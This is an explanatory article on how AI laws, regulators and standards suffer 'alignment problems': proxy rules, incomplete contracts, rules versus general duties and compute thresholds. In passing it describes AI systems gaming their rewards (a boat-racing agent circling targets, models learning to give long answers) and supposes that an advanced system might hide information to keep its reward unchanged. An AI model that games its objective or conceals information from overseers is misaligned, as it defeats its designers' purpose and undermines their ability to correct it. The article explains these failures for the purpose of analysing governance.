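# Alignment problems in AI governance: how specification and value mismatches arise in laws, regulators and standards

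## What does it mean to say that AI regulation has an alignment problem?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. This is hard because engineers cannot put a human purpose directly into a machine. They write down an objective, often a score that training pushes the system to raise, and hope that a system with a high score will also serve their purpose. Lawmakers are in a similar position. They write rules, which regulators and standards bodies turn into tests. Firms pass the tests, and the public hopes to get roughly what it voted for. Some legal scholars and computer scientists have therefore borrowed the language of AI alignment to describe what goes wrong in AI law.

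An AI system can fail to do what people want in two ways. In outer misalignment, the objective it is given is a poor statement of what they want. In inner misalignment, the objective is sound but the system does something else because it learned the wrong goal in training. A well-known parable illustrates outer misalignment. A chief executive facing a paperclip shortage orders a very powerful AI system to make as many as possible, and it kills everyone, including him, for the raw material. The system did exactly what it was told, so the fault lies entirely in the order. Inner misalignment could arise if engineers trained a warehouse robot to fetch red boxes in a building where the red boxes were always on the top shelf. The robot might learn to fetch whatever is on the top shelf, and nobody would notice until someone moved the boxes.

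Economists have long studied the human version of this as the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims differ and whose conduct it cannot fully observe. Shareholders rely on managers this way. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the theory to AI systems that act on a user's behalf. In its example, a user tells a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the system may use any platform, when it must ask permission, and whether it can hand work to other agents. The usual remedies for agency problems are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that they will work well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret and acts at enormous speed and scale. AI regulation involves both kinds of agent, because people delegate to other people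 at most stages and to software at the last.

### One public aim on its way down

Suppose most voters in the United States want fair hiring, in which employers choose people on ability, whatever their race or sex. Voters elect representatives to write the laws rather than writing them themselves. Because each vote also reflects opinions on taxes, wars and schools, legislators learn little from elections about what voters want on hiring.

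Congress banned employment discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Such a statute has to cover jobs and selection methods that nobody has thought of yet, and it leaves much unspecified (economists would call it an incomplete contract). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, added a numerical test called the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule. If an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate, that is initial evidence of disparate impact, meaning that a practice falls more heavily on one group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer hires 50 men and 35 women. The ratio is 35/50, or 70%, which is below the threshold. The employer could raise it to 80% by hiring five more women, but it could also raise it to 81% by hiring seven fewer men, which would not help any women.

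The job of defining fairness for software then often falls to a technical standards body. Equal selection rates are one definition among many. Others compare a system's errors across groups or require the same score to mean the same thing for everyone, and mathematicians have shown that some definitions cannot all hold at once. Whichever definition the standards body adopts, it makes a choice about values that voters don't see.

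An auditor comes next. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get bias audits of their automated hiring tools. The auditor sees the data that the employer can supply, and an auditor who depends on clients for income has reasons to be lenient. The employer wants to fill posts cheaply and stay out of court. A common way to make software satisfy the 80% rule is to discard the features that correlate most closely with race or sex. If one of those features was also the best predictor of job performance, the tool passes the test but assesses every applicant less accurately.

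The AI system comes last, and it learns patterns from its data, including ones nobody asked it to learn. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool because it showed bias against women.

Each party in this chain of delegation is the agent of the one above it and the principal of the one below. Each replaces its instructions with something it can act on, and these substitutions accumulate even when everyone acts in good faith.

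### Mismatch and value conflict

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues named this kind of failure the "regulatory alignment problem" in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (George Washington Law Review, December 2024). The eleven authors are lawyers and computer scientists, mostly at Stanford University. The problem has two parts. Regulatory mismatch is a gap between the value a rule should protect, the objective it states and the behaviour it produces. Value conflict is a tension, usually unnoticed by the rule's supporters, between two values that the rule cannot fully serve at once.

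Mismatch is an old idea. Guha and colleagues credit it to Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1982 that regulation sometimes fails because the tool does not fit the problem. The alignment vocabulary helps to locate the misfit, since a bad objective calls for a different repair from bad behaviour under a good one. The authors set three regulatory cases beside the paperclip story, as in this condensed version of the table from the draft by Guha and colleagues:

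| | Paperclips | Privacy | Bias | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed problem | Too few paperclips | Release of personal information | Disparities in hiring | Release of instructions for bioweapons |
| Value | Productivity | Privacy | Fairness | Safety |
| Objective | Maximise paperclips | Differential privacy | 80% rule | Restrict large language models |
| Unintended behaviour | System kills humans for material | Firms choose weak settings and mine data aggressively | Developers drop the best predictor of job performance | Users turn to smaller or proprietary models, and regulators lose sight of them |

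Mismatch runs down a column, so the paper also calls it vertical misalignment. Value conflict, or horizontal misalignment, runs across columns. The paperclip column has no value conflict because the story has one owner with one wish, which is never true of a legislature.

The privacy column needs some mathematics. Differential privacy is a way of adding random noise to results computed from personal data, so that an outsider can learn little about whether any one person's record was included. In the standard definition, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results. A method M is differentially private if

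P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The two parameters of differential privacy, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), determine how much protection people get, and larger values mean less of it. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, one person's record can make a given result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 10, it can make the result about 22,000 times as likely, and the guarantee is close to worthless. A law that requires differential privacy without setting these parameters therefore leaves the level of protection to a firm that wants the data, an outcome Guha and colleagues call "mathematical window dressing".

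Stronger privacy settings can make discrimination harder to detect, because noise that hides individuals can also blur the differences between racial groups that reviewers need to see. Privacy and equity requirements can also conflict where no noise is added, even when each is reasonable on its own. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to collect as little personal data as they can, while an executive order on racial equity required them to assess how their programmes treat different groups. Of 25 agencies, 21 reported data problems that hindered the assessments.

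*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), the policy brief that preceded the article, warns that regulating bias poses a legal difficulty as well as a technical one. Software that strictly enforces the 80% rule may resemble a quota, and American antidiscrimination law has disfavoured quotas. An employer could therefore follow the agency's 80% threshold faithfully and still depart from the statute behind it.

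The catastrophic-risk column is the most contested. It starts from a 2023 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and got four candidate pandemic pathogens and pointers on making them. Guha and colleagues reply that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could do anyway. They found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, and note that a smaller system of another type had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. Restricting large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) might therefore do little about weapons, while tighter control of laboratories and raw materials might do more. Guha and colleagues also note that a similar alarm over synthetic biology in 2010 faded.

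That comparison with Wikipedia is based on models from 2023. In June 2026, Anthropic said in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. It is still unclear how much 2026 models help novices with hands-on laboratory work, because the only known randomised trial used models from mid-2025.

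So the factual part of the bioweapons example is out of date, at least for skilled groups. The question it raises is still relevant, and the paper allowed for a different answer, acknowledging that the spread of biological risk could justify some restrictions on future versions of the most advanced models.

### The verdict on four proposals

Most of the article evaluates four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each, it considers whether the technology exists to comply and whether government has the people and powers to enforce it. It does not consider whether a legislature would pass the proposal. The article acknowledges that this limits its argument, since lawmakers may knowingly choose an ill-fitting rule when it is the only one that can pass.

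The US federal government's experience suggests that disclosure, which means telling the public about a system, is harder than it looks. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish lists of their own uses of AI, and at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial scanning of travellers because it would not class the software as AI. Some disclosure requirements are even harder to meet, since there is no agreed method for explaining why a large model gave a particular answer. Guha and colleagues conclude that disclosure works when readers can understand it, act on it and check it. By that test, performance figures are more useful than a description of a system's training data. The researchers also cite experiments in which advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and their clients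 felt less able to turn it down.

Registration sends the information to government instead. It is mainly useful for keeping track of models. If three hospitals report trouble with a model, for example, a regulator needs to know whether it is the same one. But regulators must first decide which models to list, and there is no accepted measure of dangerousness. Size and training computation serve as proxies, but Goodhart's law predicts that a measure becomes less reliable once rewards or penalties depend on it. Enforcement may also be weak. One study of registered clinical trials found that almost 55% of its sample broke federal reporting rules, despite possible fines of thousands of dollars a day, which officials had avoided imposing. The authors also see a danger that heavy paperwork would fall on the academic and open-source researchers who supply much of what is known about these models,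 which could leave the government knowing less.

Guha and colleagues most strongly criticize licensing, which forbids an activity until the government approves it. A regulator can crash-test a car because it knows how cars are used, but a general-purpose model has no single use, so it is unclear what the test should imitate. Developers also update their models so often that someone must keep deciding when an approved model has become a new one. Medicine is the main counterexample. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, so licensing AI is possible where the use is narrow and the agency knows the field. Even there, the agency has had to work out which updates an approval should cover in advance. Licences also keep competitors out, and Guha and colleagues observe in the brief that some of the companies asking for them stood to benefit.

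Auditing, which checks a system against a rule or standard, fares better, but its value depends heavily on who does the auditing and how clear the standards are. No federal agency was well placed to do the work, so it would fall to private auditors. The brief warns that with vague standards and "auditors paid as hired guns", audits may become a rubber stamp. The brief still favors them, because otherwise the government has little to rely on beyond what the industry tells it.

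Guha and colleagues' recommendations follow from that shortage of information. They would begin with adverse event reporting, which collects accounts of harm as the FDA does for medicines, supported by light registration of models. Private auditors would work under public supervision, as auditors of American listed companies do under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. They want Congress to strengthen the agencies that already deal with AI in cars, credit, housing and medicine rather than create a super-regulator that would have to absorb them or conflict with them. Lastly, they argue that politicians themselves should face the trade-offs between values, because asking engineers for a neutral standard of fairness only moves the decision to people nobody elected.

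Most of the evidence comes from securities law, food labels, clinical trials and hedge funds rather than from AI. It shows convincingly that these four kinds of rules can fail, and how. It cannot show how often AI rules fail, since in 2024 few had been in force long enough to study. The paper's own objections also apply to its favoured remedy, a duty to report incidents. This is a form of disclosure, someone has to check the reports, and the clinical-trial figures suggest that compliance is likely to be poor if nobody enforces the duty. But reporting is cheap, and a weak reporting scheme does less damage than a weak licence, because the public takes a licence to mean that a product is safe.

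The approach has also travelled outside the United States. Tlaie (2024), in *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks*, treats the European Union's AI Act as though it were an advanced AI system and looks for the ways it could miss its objectives. The comparison has limits, since firms can lobby for a different rule and citizens can repeal one, but it gives a workable map of the trouble spots:

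| Problem in AI alignment | Counterpart in governance | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| The objective misstates what people want (outer misalignment) | Mismatch between a public value and the rule | A selection ratio stands in for fairness |
| The system's behaviour departs from a sound objective (inner misalignment) | Mismatch between the rule and conduct under it | A tool meets the ratio in testing and misses it with real applicants |
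| The system meets its objective as written and defeats the purpose (specification gaming) | A firm complies on paper and defeats the purpose | An employer hires fewer men to lift the ratio |
| Developers cannot satisfy every value they want the system to respect | Value conflict | Checking for bias requires data on race that privacy rules tell firms not to keep |
| Developers cannot see why the system acts as it does | Regulators know less than the firms they oversee | The auditor relies on the employer's data |

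## Why can a law not say exactly what its makers want?

When a rule misstates what the public wants, rewriting it can only partly solve the problem, and economists who study contracts have spent decades working out why. They compare real agreements with an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which would state what the agent gets for every action in every situation that could arise. Under such a contract, even an entirely selfish agent would do what the principal wanted, but in practice nobody can write one.

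*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. This seemingly complete contract leaves out what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or whether the buyer has to pay for rotten peas. Neither party would have meant the literal answer in either case.

Contracts have gaps like this for several reasons. The parties fail to foresee some events, and for others they decide that a clause would cost more to draft or argue about in court than it would save. Some important facts, such as how carefully the farmer tended the peas in May, can't be verified by a court at a reasonable cost. Economists call these facts non-contractible. Two firms that expect to know more next year may leave a price open and plan to renegotiate it, or leave it to a judge who will have the facts by then.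 A party also sometimes keeps quiet to protect what it knows, as when a farmer whose field floods every other spring avoids proposing a flood clause.

### From peas to reward functions to statutes

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI engineers have the same drafting problem. Ideally a reward function, the formula that scores a system during training, would score every action correctly in every situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system scored highly by circling around a few targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They think engineers should plan around a reward they know is wrong, much as lawyers plan around a contract they know is incomplete.

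A farmer has interests of his own, whereas a designer chooses the machine's goal. Even so, the paper argues, the machine serves the designer's interests only as far as the stated reward matches the intended one. Where the two differ, training pushes the system towards the stated reward and away from what the designer intended, which can happen without any cunning on the system's part.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to large language models. The reward used to train these models often comes from people who choose the better of two answers, and those people see only a small sample of what users will ask. A model trained to be helpful can learn to write long answers, because long answers may score well whether or not they help anyone. The paper also points out that a term such as "no harmful bias" is underspecified,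 because what counts as harmful or as bias depends on the context. A legislature that banned harmful bias in hiring software would face the same problem.

Pistor and Xu (2002), in *Incomplete Law*, argue that this is true of law in general. Because law is inherently incomplete, a legal system has to allocate residual lawmaking power, the power to decide what the law requires where the text does not settle it. In the table below, the parallels between contracts and rewards follow Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, and the last column extends them to AI statutes.

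| Why there is a gap | Contract | AI reward | AI statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the case | A hurricane destroys the crop | A boat scores more by circling than by finishing | Legislators had chatbots in mind, and firms now sell software that acts on its own |
| Detail costs too much | The parties skip a clause on late deliveries | Engineers stop adding cases to the reward | A committee leaves the word "appropriate" undefined |
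| Nobody can verify the fact | How carefully the farmer tended the crop | No known training method can reward the behaviour | Whether managers took a safety warning seriously |
| The writers expect to learn more | The parties plan to renegotiate | Engineers plan to revise the reward after trials | The legislature leaves the details to a regulator |
| One side gains by silence | The farmer knows that the field floods | A more advanced system might hide information to keep its reward unchanged | A developer does not mention a risk that only it has seen |

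Statutes are in some ways harder to get right than contracts. Two traders who find a gap in their contract can amend it quickly, while a legislature has to assemble a majority again. Traders have also agreed to their contract, whereas a statute binds even firms that lobbied against it. And legislators have a reason to be vague that traders mostly lack, because a word like "fair" can win votes from people who could not agree on a number.

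### How courts and customs fill the gaps

Yet people sign incomplete contracts every day and mostly get what they expected. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase of water in its path. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A woman hired on the same terms, paid per box and told nothing about vases, walks around it.

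She does so because the written terms are only part of her contract. Her employer could charge her for the vase or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts and customs add unwritten terms that both sides can roughly predict. The employer can therefore risk a contract that leaves out vases, and so can she, because the same customs protect her from absurd demands, such as finishing the job after he has locked her out. The paper concludes that AI alignment will also need outside support of this kind.

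The system would need the woman's ability to predict which actions people around her will condemn. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because what people condemn depends on the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But if the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, the vase matters again.

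The robot in the example had only its reward to guide it. Language models do better because they absorb many norms from their training text, although Stańczak and colleagues note that these norms are predominantly Western. The AI system at the bottom of the chain of delegation has therefore become better at filling gaps since 2018, but it is less clear that the institutions above it have.

A duty of "reasonable care" works tolerably well for surgeons and drivers because courts can draw on generations of cases and compare a defendant's conduct with customary practice. Advanced AI has few precedents or customs. If courts look to industry practice, they will find that it is set by a handful of developers, who are also the likely defendants. Courts can also interpret a statute according to its purpose, and legislatures sometimes tell them to do so through anti-avoidance rules, but a judge needs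 some idea of what that purpose requires in the particular case.

A more basic limit is that courts wait for someone to sue. Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Law enforcement under incomplete law*, contrast them with regulators, who can act on their own initiative, and argue that courts alone may fail to deter harm when the law is incomplete. AI makes this limit worse for both small harms and very large ones. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved, and so never sue. After a catastrophe someone would sue, but a judgment would come too late to be much use.

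Contract theory suggests that residual power, the final say when a contract is silent, should go to whoever makes the most important unwritten decisions, provided they bear the results. Sometimes the simplest way to do this is to sell the whole firm to the agent. For AI safety, the person making those decisions is surely the developer. But a developer would bear the public's losses only if liability law made it pay, and the largest losses could exceed everything it owns. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention this condition in passing when they note that selling a project to an agent who knows more than the principal is a full solution only if the agent can afford it.

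The remaining option is a regulator, but its oversight may discourage developers from looking for problems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which an agent puts less effort into learning about a problem if the principal has both the right to overrule him and the information to do it well. A developer may likewise look less hard for dangerous abilities in its model if its findings will go straight to an agency that can block the release. Appointing a regulator also leaves the text of the law incomplete. *Incomplete Designs*, an article in the Texas Law Review, observes that rules for reallocating authority between institutions themselves need further decisions to fill in details and apply them to individual cases. If a statute tells an agency to act on "serious" risks, somebody still has to decide which risks are serious. An agency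 can at least do that before anyone is hurt, and revise its answer without waiting for a lawsuit.

### When a regulator can score only half the work

A gap in a law leaves something uncovered, and it can also make the written part of the law do damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) begin *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and thought a fixed salary would be better. The standard theory of incentives could not explain why the opponents might be right, because it covered only agents with a single task.

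Suppose an AI developer has 10 units of safety effort to divide between tests that a regulator can score (x) and work that the regulator cannot score (y), such as chasing up odd results and listening to staff who object to a release. Tests are useless if nobody follows up the results, and without tests there is nothing to follow up, so let the public benefit be x times y. If the regulator rewards x strongly, the developer puts all 10 units into tests, and the benefit is 10 × 0 = 0. An even split would give a benefit of 5 × 5 = 25, but the regulator would score it lower because x would be 5 instead of 10.

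In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the agent gets a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. If the regulator can measure x without error and cannot measure y at all, the best rate is

rate = V(x) − k × V(y)

Here V(x) and V(y) are the public values of one more unit of x and of y, and k is the number of units of y that the developer gives up for each unit it adds to x. At the even split, one more unit of either is worth 5. Total effort is fixed, so each unit of testing displaces one unit of other work, and k is 1. The best rate is therefore 5 − 1 × 5 = 0. The regulator should not reward test scores at all, even though the scores are perfectly accurate and the tests are valuable.

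How much the regulator should reward tests depends on k. If a separate team runs the tests and takes nothing from the other work, k is zero and the regulator should reward tests at their full value. If testing makes the other work easier, perhaps by helping staff see where to look, k is negative and the reward should exceed the tests' own value. If the score contains errors and the agent dislikes risk, the rate should be closer to zero. One remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. For example, an outside laboratory could run the scored tests, though a developer could still tune its model to pass them.

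Fixed pay is best in the model whenever the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part, as when the benefit is x times y. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward a builder for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable. A homeowner cannot easily measure attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would draw effort away from it. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, and their contracts often do reward finishing on time.

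The result assumes that agents do some work without any reward for it, which is more plausible for teachers than for companies. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that people enjoy working up to a point, and that up to that point they will divide their time as the principal asks. Companies have other motives for unrewarded safety work, including their reputation, the consciences of their staff and the fear of lawsuits. Suppose these motives produce only 4 units of effort. An even split then gives 2 × 2 = 4, which is poor but better than nothing. If they produce no effort, a regulator that doesn't reward tests gets nothing either, so it loses nothing by trying the reward.

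The result also depends on multiplying x by y. If the benefit were x plus y, 10 units of testing would be worth as much as the even split. A strong reward for tests would then do no harm, and it would do some good if it got a lazy developer to work at all. Real safety work presumably lies between the sum and the product, since a test can catch some faults even in a firm that is careless about everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from sales forces and fast-food franchises, where pay does seem to follow the pattern they predict. It can't show how much safety work AI developers would do unprompted, and the case for having a regulator put little weight on test scores depends on that amount.

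### Rules and general duties

A legislature that distrusts its own measurements can leave them out of the law and order developers to take reasonable care. Whoever decides a case then determines what reasonable care requires. Lawyers call such a command a "standard", as opposed to a rule, but "general duty" is clearer here because it can't be confused with the technical standards that engineers write. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and an order to drive at a reasonable speed is a general duty.

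*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between rules and general duties as a question of when to work out what the law requires. The lawmaker does this work in advance when writing a rule, whereas a general duty leaves it to people each time they decide how to act, and a court does it again if a dispute arises. Rules usually cost more to create but less to apply than general duties.

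Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a general duty costs nothing to write and 6 to apply in each case. A case here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, and most cases never reach a court. After n cases, the rule has cost 1,000 + n and the duty 6n, so the rule is cheaper only if there are more than 200 cases.

Now let the technology change so fast that the rule needs rewriting every year. It has to earn back its 1,000 within the year, so it needs more than 200 cases annually. With 150 cases a year, here is what each would cost over five years:

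| | Writing | Applying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that lasts five years | 1,000 | 750 | 1,750 |
| Rule rewritten every year | 5,000 | 750 | 5,750 |
| General duty | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |

The rule goes from being by far the least burdensome choice to the most burdensome only because it has aged. A sunset or review clause can force a legislature to rewrite it on time, but does not make the rewriting easier.

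By this reasoning, general duties seem to suit the most advanced AI, because the technology changes quickly and there are few firms to regulate. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which considers how specific the requirements for such systems should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards, notes that only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at once. A rule for five companies is worth writing only if it takes very little work to write or lasts a long time.

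The arithmetic, however, leaves out the harm itself. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules. If a clear rule averted one accident that would have cost 10,000, it would pay for itself in the first year even with hardly any cases. A general duty whose content is decided only after the event protects poorly against harm that nobody can undo. It also lets firms exaggerate their costs, because a developer that knows those costs better than the court does can argue that the precaution it skipped was unreasonably expensive.

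Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, two questions that people often confuse. The complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct applies to simple rules, but a lawmaker can write a complicated one, with different speed limits for rain, darkness and lorries. A court can also apply a general duty crudely. An AI law that fits its purpose badly may therefore need more detail, or it may instead need someone to decide later with better information.

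### The same arithmetic in actual AI laws

The European Union's AI Act uses both forms, in places much as Kaplow's comparison would suggest. A compute threshold, a fixed quantity of training computation, helps determine which general-purpose models come under the Act's strictest duties. Every developer of such models has to know whether it is covered, so it is useful for the answer to be easy to find. The few developers above the threshold then have a general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Spelling out that duty would require a long rule that very few developers would need.

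Kaplow's comparison fits less well for the systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software for hiring or for judging whether someone can repay a loan. Many firms make or use these systems, which points towards rules, yet the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and relies on technical standards bodies to supply the detail. In effect, Europe does intend to have rules here, but the legislature has delegated the work of writing them. Legislators may also have chosen "appropriate" because they couldn't agree on anything firmer. Kaplow's comparison can show which form would cost less, but it doesn't account for whether legislators would pass that form.

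New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to a scored test. The auditor calculates selection rates for different groups, and the employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no passing score. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this choice, because a heavy penalty for a bad ratio between those rates would tempt employers to improve the ratio at the expense of whatever it doesn't measure. But without a passing score, an employer with no other reason to care about fairness can publish a poor figure and carry on as before, at least until a rejected applicant uses it in court.

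Colorado tried to combine a general duty with a checklist. Its AI Act, as signed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It presumed that a firm had done so if it had completed certain listed steps, including impact assessments and notices to consumers. The presumption makes the duty cheaper to apply, as Kaplow recommends when many firms have to apply it. But it also gives a firm under pressure a strong reason to put its effort into the paperwork rather than the care itself. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, so at that point nobody had been able to observe how firms would respond.

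California left developers to fill the gap. Its 2025 law on advanced AI requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework stating which risks they test for and what they will do about them, and they can be fined up to $1 million for breaking these commitments. The law does not need a yearly rewrite, because each developer updates its own framework, and the people who know most about the models do the drafting. But the state can check a developer only against what the developer chose to write, and a framework that promises less is easier to comply with.

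## What goes wrong when a rule relies on a proxy for risk?

California's law on advanced AI has to specify which developers it covers before any of them writes a safety framework. Ideally it would cover those whose models could do the most harm. Nobody can measure potential harm directly, so the law uses the amount of computation that went into training a model and the developer's revenue. Both are proxies, measurable quantities that a rule uses in place of what it is meant to target.

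Training compute is the number of basic arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A thousand of these chips running at full capacity would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start by multiplying the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiplying the result by six.

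That convenience largely explains the choice. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that officials came to define the most advanced AI by inputs they could count, such as training compute and chip performance, rather than by what the systems did in use.

### What the laws count

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
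| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million in the previous year | Over $500 million in the previous year |
| Can the law reach a model below the threshold? | Yes, if the European Commission designates it | No | No |
| Can a developer argue that a model above it is safe enough to exempt? | Yes | No | No |

In Europe, the compute threshold is only evidence of a model's capabilities. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still gave that figure in October 2026. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

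California and New York use a compute threshold as a definition. Under SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". These developers must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

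The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two numbers and divides these duties the same way. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a 2026 amendment replaced this test with the revenue test.

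The change matters for a well-funded start-up with no sales. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation for a 10^26 training run would cost about $70 million. At that price, a start-up that trained a single model with twice as much computation would have spent $140 million and counted as large under New York's original test. Under the amended test, the state requires no safety framework from it, however capable the model is.

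### Four kinds of failure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers use it to control events. This became known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to lump together under that name. It considers a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and so sets a cutoff at some value of the proxy, such as a compute threshold.

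Regressional Goodhart happens even if nobody cheats. A proxy is the true quantity plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also favors large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The team will be tall, but it will leave out some shorter players who would have been better. Similarly, a compute threshold will cover some mediocre models that took an enormous amount of computation to train.

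Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out how bad this can get. Suppose that risk and error are unrelated and both follow a bell curve. Let a be the variance of risk and b the variance of the error. For models with a high proxy score,

expected risk ≈ a / (a + b) × score

with both measured from their averages. If a is 3 and b is 1, models that score 4 points above average are about 3 points above average in actual risk. As the regulator raises the line, the proxy becomes useless for ranking the models above it, although the group as a whole keeps getting riskier. The paper calls this case benign, and it suits a threshold, which only has to separate a risky group from the rest. But when very large errors are fairly common, choosing higher scores can mean choosing mostly error. In one of the paper's examples the true quantity then falls towards zero.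 It is an open question which kind of error training compute has.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works in the range where people studied it and fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer predict the damage. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that no deployed model had then reached that level, and that none of the policies with compute thresholds explained the choice of number. Officials were extrapolating from smaller models, and Hooker argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

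Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that the wind slows down. Governments that restrict chips, or impose extra duties above a compute threshold, give AI developers a reason to get more capability from less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that American-led export controls put most Chinese companies in this position, and that researchers often publish their efficiency improvements. If so, 10^25 FLOP now produces more capability for everybody, including developers who never thought about the threshold. It is hard to say how much of this is due to regulation, because compute is expensive and companies would want to save it anyway.

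Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone who knows what the regulator measures games that measure for their own ends. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text. The training compute is 6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion, or 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold of 10^25. Using 16 trillion tokens instead reduces it to 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because a developer who uses less gets a weaker model. That is true of large cuts, but a model trained on 6% less text is probably almost as good.

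### What training compute leaves out

A developer can also make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher and stays below 10^25 FLOP, though it notes that the Commission could still classify the student based on its capabilities. California and New York do not provide for classification by capability. Both states count the compute used for any fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or reinforcement learning (training by reward) of an existing model, but their definitions do not mention the compute used for a separate teacher.

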